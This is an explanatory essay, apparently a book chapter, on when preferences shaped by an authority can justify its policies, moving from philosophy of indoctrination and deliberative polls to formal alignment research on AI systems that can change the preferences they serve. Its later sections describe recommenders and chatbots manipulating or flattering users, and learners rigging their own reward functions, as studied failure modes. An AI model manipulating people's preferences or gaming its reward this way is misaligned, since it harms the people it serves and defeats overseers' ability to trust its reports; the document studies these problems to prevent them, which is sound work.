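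The result depends heavily on how the observer counts residents whose approval the filter rejects. Suppose exactly 700 valley residents changed their minds and the filter rejects all their approvals. If the observer drops these residents, 300 remain, of whom 200 approve. Support for the move is now 67 per cent, although it was only 20 per cent before the programme began, because the dropped residents all used to object. It would be better to treat their views as unknown, which puts genuine support between 200 and 900 residents.

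### Every society teaches its own values

Every stable society teaches its members to accept it. As Newey notes, children learn obedience throughout their schooling, not only in citizenship lessons, and the state decides who learns what and when. But the state also compels children to learn Boyle's law about the pressure of gases, and this is no reason to doubt the law. The principle would therefore discount far too much if it ruled out everything people learn under compulsion.

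Aytac and Rossi reply that a maths teacher may believe in her own authority out of self-interest, but she has no similar stake in Pythagoras's theorem. A student who understands the proof also no longer has to take her word for it. Most patients can't check their doctor's reasoning, but they can compare doctors' results with those of faith healers. A lesson that the ruling group are natural rulers is different, because it concerns the power of the group that teaches it.

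Civic education is a harder case, because children in democracies learn that democracy is good from schools that democratic governments run, and they may be learning something true. Aytac and Rossi accept that a belief with a suspect history can be true. They object to supporting absolute monarchy because of childhood indoctrination, but not to supporting it because Hobbes's *Leviathan* was convincing. They also accept that their test might count against beliefs that support many states, corporations and families, and see this as an advantage. Rossi adds that the aim is to reduce power's effects on people's understanding, since nobody can eliminate them, and that official stories deserve less trust where power is more unequal.

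A test that counts against almost every government cannot by itself distinguish the valley authority from an ordinary town council. A more useful difference is whether people can contest official views. A council may run schools that praise local democracy while the newspapers call its members corrupt. Aytac and Rossi think open dispute tends to weed out the most biased beliefs, though they don't assume it leads people to the truth. In the valley, critics had no comparable news service and saw the good jobs go to people who praised the town.

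The political theorists Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene, whose argument Rossi discusses, reject the principle altogether. They follow the sociologist Max Weber in allowing that power can be legitimate even if it produces its own acceptance. They think a rule against using power to shape beliefs would be a moral demand. That would be awkward for Williams, a political realist who wanted to derive standards for politics from the nature of politics instead of from morality.

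Aytac finds a different tension. Williams distinguished political rule from domination and meant the principle to detect subtle domination. But citizens might accept a state because its rule over outsiders gives their own group a flattering identity. Under the principle, their acceptance then doesn't count, because the state's power produced it, even though the state has neither threatened nor indoctrinated them. Aytac concludes that the principle detects circular reasoning, which can occur without domination, and that Williams's theory of the state needs a narrower version of it.

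This is a serious problem for Williams's theory but a smaller one for an observer interpreting approvals. The flattered citizens' support is poor evidence that the state rules well, whether or not it dominates them. However, discounting their support doesn't establish that anyone has wronged them. Sleat (2025) argues in *Against realist ideology critique* that trying to criticise ideology without appealing to morality is misguided. A court deciding what the authority owes the residents would certainly need moral judgements as well as a history of their beliefs.

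### Bringing up the next generation

An authority can transform a population's views without changing any adult's mind. Suppose it teaches only the valley's children. Each year the 20 oldest residents die and are replaced by 20 school-leavers, 95 per cent of whom approve of moving. If approval among the original adults was the same at every age, it will rise from 200 to 800 in 40 years. An inspector looking for changed minds would find none, even though the policy shaped the people whose approval seems to justify it.

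The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed the parental version of this problem in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He argued that adults must hold some rights in trust for children. A small child can't choose a religion or a career, but her parents can violate her right to choose later by closing off her options now. One of his examples was *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to withdraw their children from school after the eighth grade. A child brought up this way might become a contented Amish farmer, but her contentment would not show that her parents had left her future open.

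Feinberg recognised that parents can't simply aim at what will fulfil the child as an adult, because what fulfils her will depend partly on the interests they encourage. He replied that she has her own temperament and talents from early on, which parents can work with, and that she contributes more to her own development as she grows.

No upbringing can keep every option open, since time spent practising the violin can't be spent playing football. Feinberg's standard is still useful in the valley. A school that taught both farming and town trades, and let children spend time in both places, would leave them better able to choose than one that made farming unthinkable.

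Matthew Clayton sets a stricter standard in *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006). He argues that parents, like governments, have power over people who did not choose to be under it, and use it in ways that profoundly affect their lives. Many liberals think that governments should not base laws on a religion, or on any other view of the good life that reasonable citizens may reject. Clayton applies a similar restriction to parents. They may teach a child to treat others justly, but they should not enrol her in a religion, even one she will be free to leave. He objects to their enrolling her without her agreement, so her later gratitude does not remove the objection.

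This seems very demanding for families, since a farmer could hardly hide her love of the land from her daughter. The authority has no such excuse, and its influence is broader. Different parents pass on different attachments, so the next generation will contain people who can argue with one another, whereas a single school programme may give all the children the same attachment and leave nobody to question it.

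### Counting approvals that share a cause

Large numbers of approvals seem to make the authority's case stronger, but this depends on how independent they are. Bayes' rule, applied earlier to one resident, also works for several. Say that each resident approves with probability 0.6 if the move is legitimate and 0.4 if it isn't, so that one approval favours legitimacy by 1.5 to 1. If ten residents make up their minds independently and all approve, their approvals favour it by

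1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

If one campaign determined all ten answers, the first answer reveals the other nine. The ten approvals together then favour legitimacy by no more than 1.5 to 1. If the campaign would have won everyone over whether or not the move was legitimate, the approvals provide no evidence of legitimacy.

Usually an observer won't know whether the answers share a cause. Let q be the probability that a single campaign determined them all, with the same chances of 0.6 and 0.4 that everyone approves. The strength of ten approvals is then

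[0.6q + 0.6¹⁰(1 − q)] / [0.4q + 0.4¹⁰(1 − q)]

| Probability of a single campaign | Ten approvals favour legitimacy by |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58 to 1 |
| 1% | 2.9 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100% | 1.5 to 1 |

Even a 1 per cent chance of a campaign removes most of the evidence. Ten independent people rarely all agree, even when the move is legitimate, so unanimity suggests a campaign. In this example, eight approvals and two refusals would be stronger evidence of legitimacy than ten approvals. The refusals would show that no single campaign had determined the answers, and the ten answers together would favour legitimacy by 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1. But real campaigns leave some people unpersuaded, so the 100 objectors in the valley don't show that the other 900 thought for themselves.

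Ten residents who read the same newspaper may provide little more evidence than one, but the move would uproot ten households, so their interests still count in full.

### Growing up farther together

Shared causes could also affect CEV, which acts where humanity's extrapolated wishes cohere. A common source doesn't reduce coherence, so a campaign that gave billions of people the same strong, settled wish would produce a great deal of coherence.

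CEV simulates people growing up "farther together" and influencing one another because Yudkowsky doesn't want to predict the person you would become "if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell". As the simulated people talk more, they become more likely to agree, but their agreement becomes less informative because one persuasive speaker may have convinced them all. A designer could extrapolate people separately first and then together. If discussion changed the result, the designer could check whether people had changed their minds because of an argument or because of who was making it.

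CEV's provision for leaving out some social influences is circular in the way Williams objected to. Which influences are left out would depend on the extrapolated wishes of the people concerned, and people shaped by the authority's classes would probably want those classes included.

One possible solution is to extrapolate the residents without the classes, then ask those versions of them whether the extrapolation should include the classes. If only people who had attended the classes wanted to keep them, that would be a reason to leave the classes out. Like consulting the residents of year zero, this check could also exclude good influences whose value is hard to see beforehand.

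Yudkowsky acknowledges that the programmers' starting definition of volition may matter. Different satisfactory definitions might lead to different final ones, each approved by its own standards, or they might all lead to similar ones. He suggests that CEV could survey the possibilities to see whether one clearly stands out. He also insists that the programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else, but whoever decides which conversations to simulate may influence the outcome more than any voter.

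### Deliberative polls

Researchers have tried something like informed collective reflection with real people. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which researchers survey a random sample of the public and then give participants briefing materials that advisers with opposing views have checked. The participants discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question competing experts, and retake the survey. They answer privately and don't have to reach a consensus, which reduces the pressure to conform.

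For America in One Room, Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 registered voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment, while a control group of 844 people only answered the surveys. Among Republican participants, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democrats became less keen on some expensive new programmes. Participants from the two parties moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, and felt less hostile towards each other.

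The researchers contacted both groups again about a year later and found that the participants had voted differently from the control group. The researchers attributed the difference to greater political engagement. In 2021, 962 people took part in a similar event on climate and energy, meeting online in small groups with software instead of human moderators.

The control group makes it likely that the weekend itself changed people's minds, but a skilful campaign could also have produced large changes. The case for calling these changes reflection depends on the event's design, and critics point out that the organisers choose the topics, the proposals, the briefing materials and the experts. In 2010 AmericaSpeaks held public discussions of the federal budget across the United States, in a format similar to a deliberative poll, with funding from a foundation set up by Peter G. Peterson, a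 prominent campaigner against deficits. Critics complained that the materials took for granted that reducing the deficit was urgent. A perfectly balanced list of ways to reduce it would not have answered this complaint. The valley authority could likewise organise a fair debate about which part of the town the residents should move to, without letting them discuss whether to move at all.

One safeguard would be to let opponents organise separate polls. The authority could prepare the materials for one random sample of residents, and a farmers' association could prepare them for another. If both samples favoured the move, the result would be hard to blame on either side's materials. If they disagreed, the gap would show how much the choice of organiser affected the result. But both samples would already have lived through ten years of the programme, and a weekend of information would probably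 do little to reduce their shame at being farmers.

Even a well-run poll covers only the people who attend. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that other citizens have no good reason to defer blindly to the conclusions of a small group that has deliberated. If 100 residents spent a weekend on the question and came to favour the move, the authority could publish the arguments that changed their minds, but it could not claim that the other 900 had agreed.

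## Formal models of systems that can change the preferences they serve

The valley authority set out to change the residents' minds, but an AI system could do the same without anyone intending it. Suppose a company trains a news app to keep residents satisfied, and there is more news about the town than about farming. People who love the town will be easier to satisfy, so a system that learns by trial and error may get better ratings by making farmers prefer town life. AI researchers have built mathematical models of this problem, which must specify exactly whose preferences a system should serve and at what time.

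### Rewards that change

Designers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. The reward function never changes, so the model does not account for a person who changes her mind.

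Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the model to include her. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, which include anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
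- A, the system's possible actions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step.

Because the action affects θ′, the system can change how the person will score its later actions. The model also lets a person in one cognitive state score what happens to her in another state. For example, a resident can say today how much she dislikes the idea of being indoctrinated and happy about it.

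If one policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the system can follow it. If no such policy exists, the problem is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which reward functions count.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores each step at 10 if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to being shown more. Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H, and showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100(H − 1). Showing him conspiracy theories therefore earns less than doing nothing over two steps (0 against 20) but more over three (100 against 30).

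Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions and a change that she can't reverse. A system that adds up her scores as she gives them, and plans far enough ahead, will have an incentive to change her if her long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it. Planning only one step ahead prevents this in Bob's case, but it encourages other kinds of influence. A system that considers only the next click may choose clickbait, because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

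### Three ways to treat a resident

Suppose a system can leave a resident alone, manipulate her into endorsing the move, or discuss the move with her. If it leaves her alone, she keeps her initial preferences. The table gives invented scores for how well each action turns out for her.

| Action | By her initial preferences | By her resulting preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 5 | 5 |
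| Engineer her endorsement | 1 | 9 |
| Discuss the move with her | 4 | 8 |

A system that goes by her initial preferences leaves her alone, while one that goes by her resulting preferences engineers her endorsement, which has the highest score in that column, 9. A cautious designer might forbid any action that is worse than leaving her alone by either set of preferences. This rules out engineering, which loses four points by her initial preferences, but it also rules out discussion, which loses one point that might represent only an uncomfortable afternoon of argument.

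Many people would choose discussion here, but none of the three rules selects it. The cautious rule fails because it rejects any option that involves even the smallest loss by her initial preferences, and the other two fail because each ignores one of the columns.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might give the system.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main problem |
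|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards influence that raises later scores |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Rewards influence even more, because her earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Blocks later changes of mind, and can still reward influence |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had if the system had done nothing | Gives up on helping her improve on them, and can still reward influence |
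| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Forbids helpful influence as well as harmful |
| Myopic reward | Those she has at that step, with no planning ahead | Rewards influence that pays immediately, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice, and can still reward influence |
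| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Forbids too much when these sets disagree |

Some existing systems have objectives similar to those that reward influence. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time uses something like real-time reward. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of finished responses, which is closer to final reward, and a chatbot can earn a good rating by flattering the rater. The authority also argues from final reward when it appeals to the 900 approvals.

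Initial reward can encourage influence, which is surprising because the system gains nothing by making the person easier to please. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, who most wants to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become one. He then finds that he hates the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved. Initial reward can also trap people. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first interacts with him, it will try to keep him one, even if he changes his mind by chance.

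They class CEV as a privileged reward, because it would judge everything by the preferences people would have under idealised conditions. This classification doesn't give a designer a way to find those preferences. Derek's case also applies, because pursuing what a person's idealised self values could turn the actual person into someone with different values.

ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, requires the system's policy to score at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have, a condition they call unambiguous desirability. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system picks one for which no alternative scores higher under some reward function without scoring lower under another. This allows influence that all the person's possible selves would welcome, but it also gives a veto to selves who never come to exist. If the system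 could turn the resident into someone who hates discussion, that possible self can veto discussion.

### What the scores leave out

A better formula might not help, because the same numbers can describe cases that call for opposite decisions. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is lying on the couch, tired and looking at her phone. An AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. All the scores and transitions are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but not to show Bob conspiracy theories, and no formula that uses only the scores and transitions can produce both decisions.

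The valley example has the same limitation. Engineering scored 1 and 9, but the medication for Sharon, the painter with depression, might get the same scores. A mild programme of flattery might also score 4 and 8, as discussion did.

One could object that these models leave out relevant facts, such as whether the person could reason about what was happening to her. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but they think it would be very difficult to include everything relevant and learn it from people. A designer could add a variable for whether an action bypasses someone's reasoning, and penalise actions that do. The model would then rely on the designer's account of bypassing, an idea in which philosophers have found many difficulties.

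Carroll and colleagues also prove that a designer who has settled on any objective can turn the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process, if necessary by adding the whole history to the state. The designer can therefore implement any answer to the question of whose preferences count, but has to find that answer outside the mathematics. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of changing preferences. But an optimising system may search through thousands of ways to make someone grateful, which people helping their friends usually don't do.

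### Learning preferences without steering them

So far the system has known the resident's preferences exactly. A real system has to learn them, often while already acting on what it has learned, so it may be able to influence what it learns. Stuart Armstrong, who described the siren worlds, later studied this problem with Leike and colleagues in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). The paper uses the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. She can expect a reward of 10 if she learns that she should be a banker, but only 1 if she learns that she should be a doctor, because that reward is harder to earn.

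Suppose she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor". She can determine which answer she gets by choosing whom to ask, and if she wants the highest reward she will ask her mother. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable. A process is unriggable if the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the learner might end up with is the same whatever policy the learner follows.

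Now suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The process is then unriggable, because she can't make banking the more likely answer by choosing which parent to ask. But it is still influenceable, because if her parents would disagree, the answer depends on which one she asks.

In an uninfluenceable process, facts about the world determine which reward function is right, and the learner's actions only help her discover those facts. If h is the history of her actions and observations, and μ stands for one way the world could be, then

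P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum covers every possible μ. The process is uninfluenceable if a fixed rule P(R | μ) makes this equation hold for every reward function R and every complete history. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either one only tells the child which kind of world she lives in.

The valley programme is riggable because the authority could get residents to approve of either the town or farming by choosing which to praise. If it instead picked one of two equally persuasive teachers without knowing which place each teacher preferred, it could not steer residents towards a particular view. But their views might still depend on which teacher it picked.

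Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process has the same average reward function, after every complete history, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of possible worlds. The same behaviour is therefore optimal under both processes.

Riggable processes can lead to absurd choices. Suppose the child loses one point if she asks her mother, whichever career she ends up with. She will still ask her mother, because she would get 9 points that way and only 1 by asking her father, even though asking her mother is worse by both a banker's standards and a doctor's. The researchers prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the learner accept a guaranteed loss of this kind.

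In a simulation, a learner moved around a small grid with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the learner avoided asking them and took the money. By avoiding an answer it could predict, it earned a nominal 4.9 points, because its learning process treated both careers as equally likely to be right until it asked. Judged by the answer its parents would have given, it earned −0.1.

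### Deciding in advance what counts as evidence

To make learning uninfluenceable, a designer has to write down P(R | μ) before the system starts. This rule specifies what a person's preferences are in every possible world, so it determines what counts as evidence about them. In the valley, it would have to specify whether the residents' preferences are the ones they report in year ten, the ones they had in year zero, or the ones they would have after ten years of balanced news. The designer can't leave this to the residents' later advice, because the system might influence that advice. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They also point out that even a simple rule such as "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent".

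Being uninfluenceable doesn't make the rule a good one. A system that takes the residents' preferences to be whatever the authority's founder wrote down in 1950 has nothing to gain by influencing them, but it serves them badly. The researchers' chess example supports the same conclusion. A coin toss decides whether a player should aim for white or black to win, and the player plays that colour. Before the toss, the player can swap the two aims without changing which side it will play. Each aim remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the player makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. By the partial converse, some uninfluenceable process would recommend exactly the same behaviour.

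Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If a designer tells a system to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope during the next hour, the system can write the message itself. If the designer instead tells it to maximise the reward someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, writing the message gains it nothing. This protects people from manipulation by the system but not by anyone else. If the authority's programme would have run anyway, the imaginary envelope would still contain 900 approvals.

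### Penalising changes in preferences

Another approach lets the system influence people but penalises it for doing so. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose this for recommenders, the systems that choose which posts or videos people see. They train a model on users' past choices to predict, before a new recommender is released, how it would change users' preferences. They then compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", changes that the designers have some reason to trust.

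One proposal uses two standards of comparison, the user's initial preferences and how her preferences would develop if she saw a random selection of items, which it calls natural preference shifts. The recommender then earns points for items that suit her current, initial and natural preferences.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. They compared two recommenders that planned ahead, one with the penalty and one without. The table gives their average total scores.

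| Preferences used for scoring | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender drove users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. Users were highly engaged, but the items they saw had negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent and kept preferences much closer to both standards. It still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on predicted users instead of the simulated ones. But they had deliberately built a setting that rewarded manipulation, so the results don't show how often real recommenders manipulate people.

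In the three-action example, the resident's natural preferences are the same as her initial ones. With equal weights, leaving her alone scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, engineering scores 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, and discussion scores 8 + 4 + 4 = 16. The system therefore chooses discussion, which is a better result than a rule forbidding any loss would give.

The result depends on how intensely the engineered resident approves. If engineering scored 15 by her resulting preferences, its total would be 17 and it would win. The designer could give the older preferences more weight, but if her resulting score rose above 17, no weighting would select discussion. Any weight low enough for discussion to beat leaving her alone would also let engineering beat discussion. (Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to her before and after the change.)

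Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their list of safe shifts leaves out many harmless changes, so the penalty will discourage some good recommendations. Choosing stories at random can also go wrong, since residents will still get a slanted picture if the authority produces all the news in the valley.

### Removing the incentive

A penalty requires the designer to decide how bad each change is. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to avoid this by giving the system nothing to gain from changing preferences. They call a part of the world delicate if a good reward for it is hard to write and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. They treat users' preferences as an example.

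An action can raise the system's reward by several causal paths. A news app might earn a click because it loads quickly, or because last month's stories changed what the reader cares about. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that don't pass through the delicate part, in this case the reader's preferences. The designer scores an action by the reward it would earn if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action.

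Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective, the designer scores the short path as if the person were still there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent will take the short path. Similarly, a system with this objective would not engineer the residents itself, but it might take advantage of residents someone else had engineered.

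An agent without an incentive to change people can still change them by accident. A news app, for example, might frighten residents about floods simply because frightening stories get clicks. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add that their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to cause harm. They tested the method in a simulation where users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. It slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, but it didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some.

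It is also hard to work out what would have happened under the default action. The paper shows that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't generally identify these effects, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

If the default in the three-action example is to leave the resident alone, this method scores every action by her initial preferences, so the system leaves her alone. This may be acceptable for a news app, which has other ways of being useful. It is less satisfactory for a system meant to help people think, because much of the benefit comes from changes in what they believe and want.

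### Comparing with doing nothing

Several of these proposals need a description of what would have happened without the system. Max Harms's *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024) proposes comparing a person's values with what they would be if the AI did nothing, and penalising the AI for any difference. Byrnes discusses this proposal in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Harms offers it only as a stopgap, because he doesn't know how to define the difference between good and bad influence. He accepts that it would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy.

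Byrnes thinks Harms understates this drawback, because true information also changes what people want. A resident who learns that her house will probably flood may want to leave it, and an AI that followed Harms's rule strictly would have a reason not to tell her. (After Harms replied, Byrnes added that this objection might be overstated.) Proposals to minimise an AI's overall impact have a similar problem, since good advice can change someone's life as much as manipulation can.

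It can also be unclear what counts as doing nothing. If residents rely on one news service, closing it would change their views too. The result also depends on when the comparison starts. Suppose the authority hands its programme over to an AI in year ten, and the designers compare the AI's effects with what would happen if it did nothing from then on. The residents already approve of the town, so by this measure an AI that keeps them approving has hardly changed anything. Starting from year zero instead raises the same questions about starting points as extrapolating the residents' preferences.

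Byrnes discusses judging influence instead by what the person would eventually work out on her own, given unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. Influence would count as counsel if it moved her towards those conclusions and as manipulation if it moved her away. He thinks this is worth considering but doesn't know how to train an AI to have it as a goal. As a test of manipulation, it would also be circular, because the imagined reflection must itself be free of manipulation.

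### New information and new desires

One reply to Byrnes is that learning a fact can change what someone wants without changing what she ultimately cares about. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish informed preferences from genuinely changed ones in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). A system could then be allowed to inform people but not to alter their underlying values.

For example, suppose a resident values a dry farm at 10, a flooded farm at 0 and a home in town at 7. If she thinks the chance of a flood is 0.1, staying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her, and she stays. If she learns that the chance is 0.5, staying is worth 5, and she prefers the town, although her values haven't changed. Her neighbour starts with the same values and still thinks the chance is 0.1, but classes make him ashamed of farming, so he values the farm 3 points less, whether dry or flooded. Staying is now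 worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−3) = 6 to him, so he also prefers the town.

A system that observed only their choices could not tell them apart. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to treat a change of belief as a change in someone's reward function. But they point out that current methods learn a mixture of preferences, beliefs, moods and biases from people's feedback, and they doubt that anyone can separate these completely.

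Even a perfect separation would not be enough, because the slanted news service mainly changes beliefs. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a designer could score each step by what the person would think if her beliefs were correct, so that the system would gain nothing by misleading her. This would help with slanted reports of floods, but not with reports that, without misleading residents, make them care more about the valley's old graves.

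Distinguishing beliefs from desires might make path-specific objectives more useful for teaching, where Byrnes pointed out that an AI has to care whether the listener understands. A designer could reward the AI when a resident correctly estimates her flood risk, while treating her desires as delicate. The AI would then have a reason to improve its explanation, but no reason to prefer that she end up wanting to move. Because beliefs and desires are hard to separate, this approach is most promising for narrow questions with checkable answers and least promising for questions about what is worth caring about.

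### Preferences about changing

A person may also have preferences about how her preferences change. For instance, she might welcome being talked out of a view but hate being shamed out of it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues discussed such preferences in a 2022 call for research on preference change. The DR-MDP can represent them only indirectly, because each reward function scores the system's action and the states of the world, but not the person's change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score this change directly.

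That would change the result in the three-action example. Suppose the resident's initial preferences add 2 points for changing her mind through discussion and subtract 5 for engineering. Her initial scores are then 5 for leaving her alone, −4 for engineering and 6 for discussion, so a system that serves her initial preferences now chooses discussion. A rule against any loss would also allow discussion, as long as the other preferences it covers rate discussion at least as highly as leaving her alone. The cases of Bob and Diana left out the information in these new points. Diana may be glad that someone gets her off the couch, whereas Bob doesn't want anyone to turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

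This seems the most promising of the formal proposals, because it relies on the person's own preferences about which influences to accept. But it works only if she has those preferences before the influence begins. Many residents will never have considered whether they would mind a news service that reported only the valley's floods. Others may object to changes that would be good for them, as Sharon objects to her medication. And if the system asks residents after the programme has begun, the classes may already have changed these preferences along with their others.

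More recent work tries to model how different kinds of preference develop together. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat alignment as a problem of controlling how a person's preferences develop over time, instead of satisfying a fixed set. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. These layers could help a designer describe how a resident's preferences have changed. If she decides to sell her barn because she has learned about the floods, a practical goal has changed to serve values she already had. If she no longer thinks of herself as a farmer, a commitment tied to her identity has changed, and a system might need a stronger justification for causing that.

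Kanwal and Tran want the development of people's values to be reflectively endorsed and bounded against manipulation, among other conditions. The manipulation condition requires a measure of manipulation that doesn't depend on endorsement.

They also review evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them, so asking for a choice, a rating or a price can produce different answers. This complicates uninfluenceable learning, which assumes that facts about the world determine what a person prefers before anyone asks. If a resident makes up her mind about the move during an interview, the earlier facts may determine only how she would respond to each possible interview. The designer's rule would then have to specify which interview counts.
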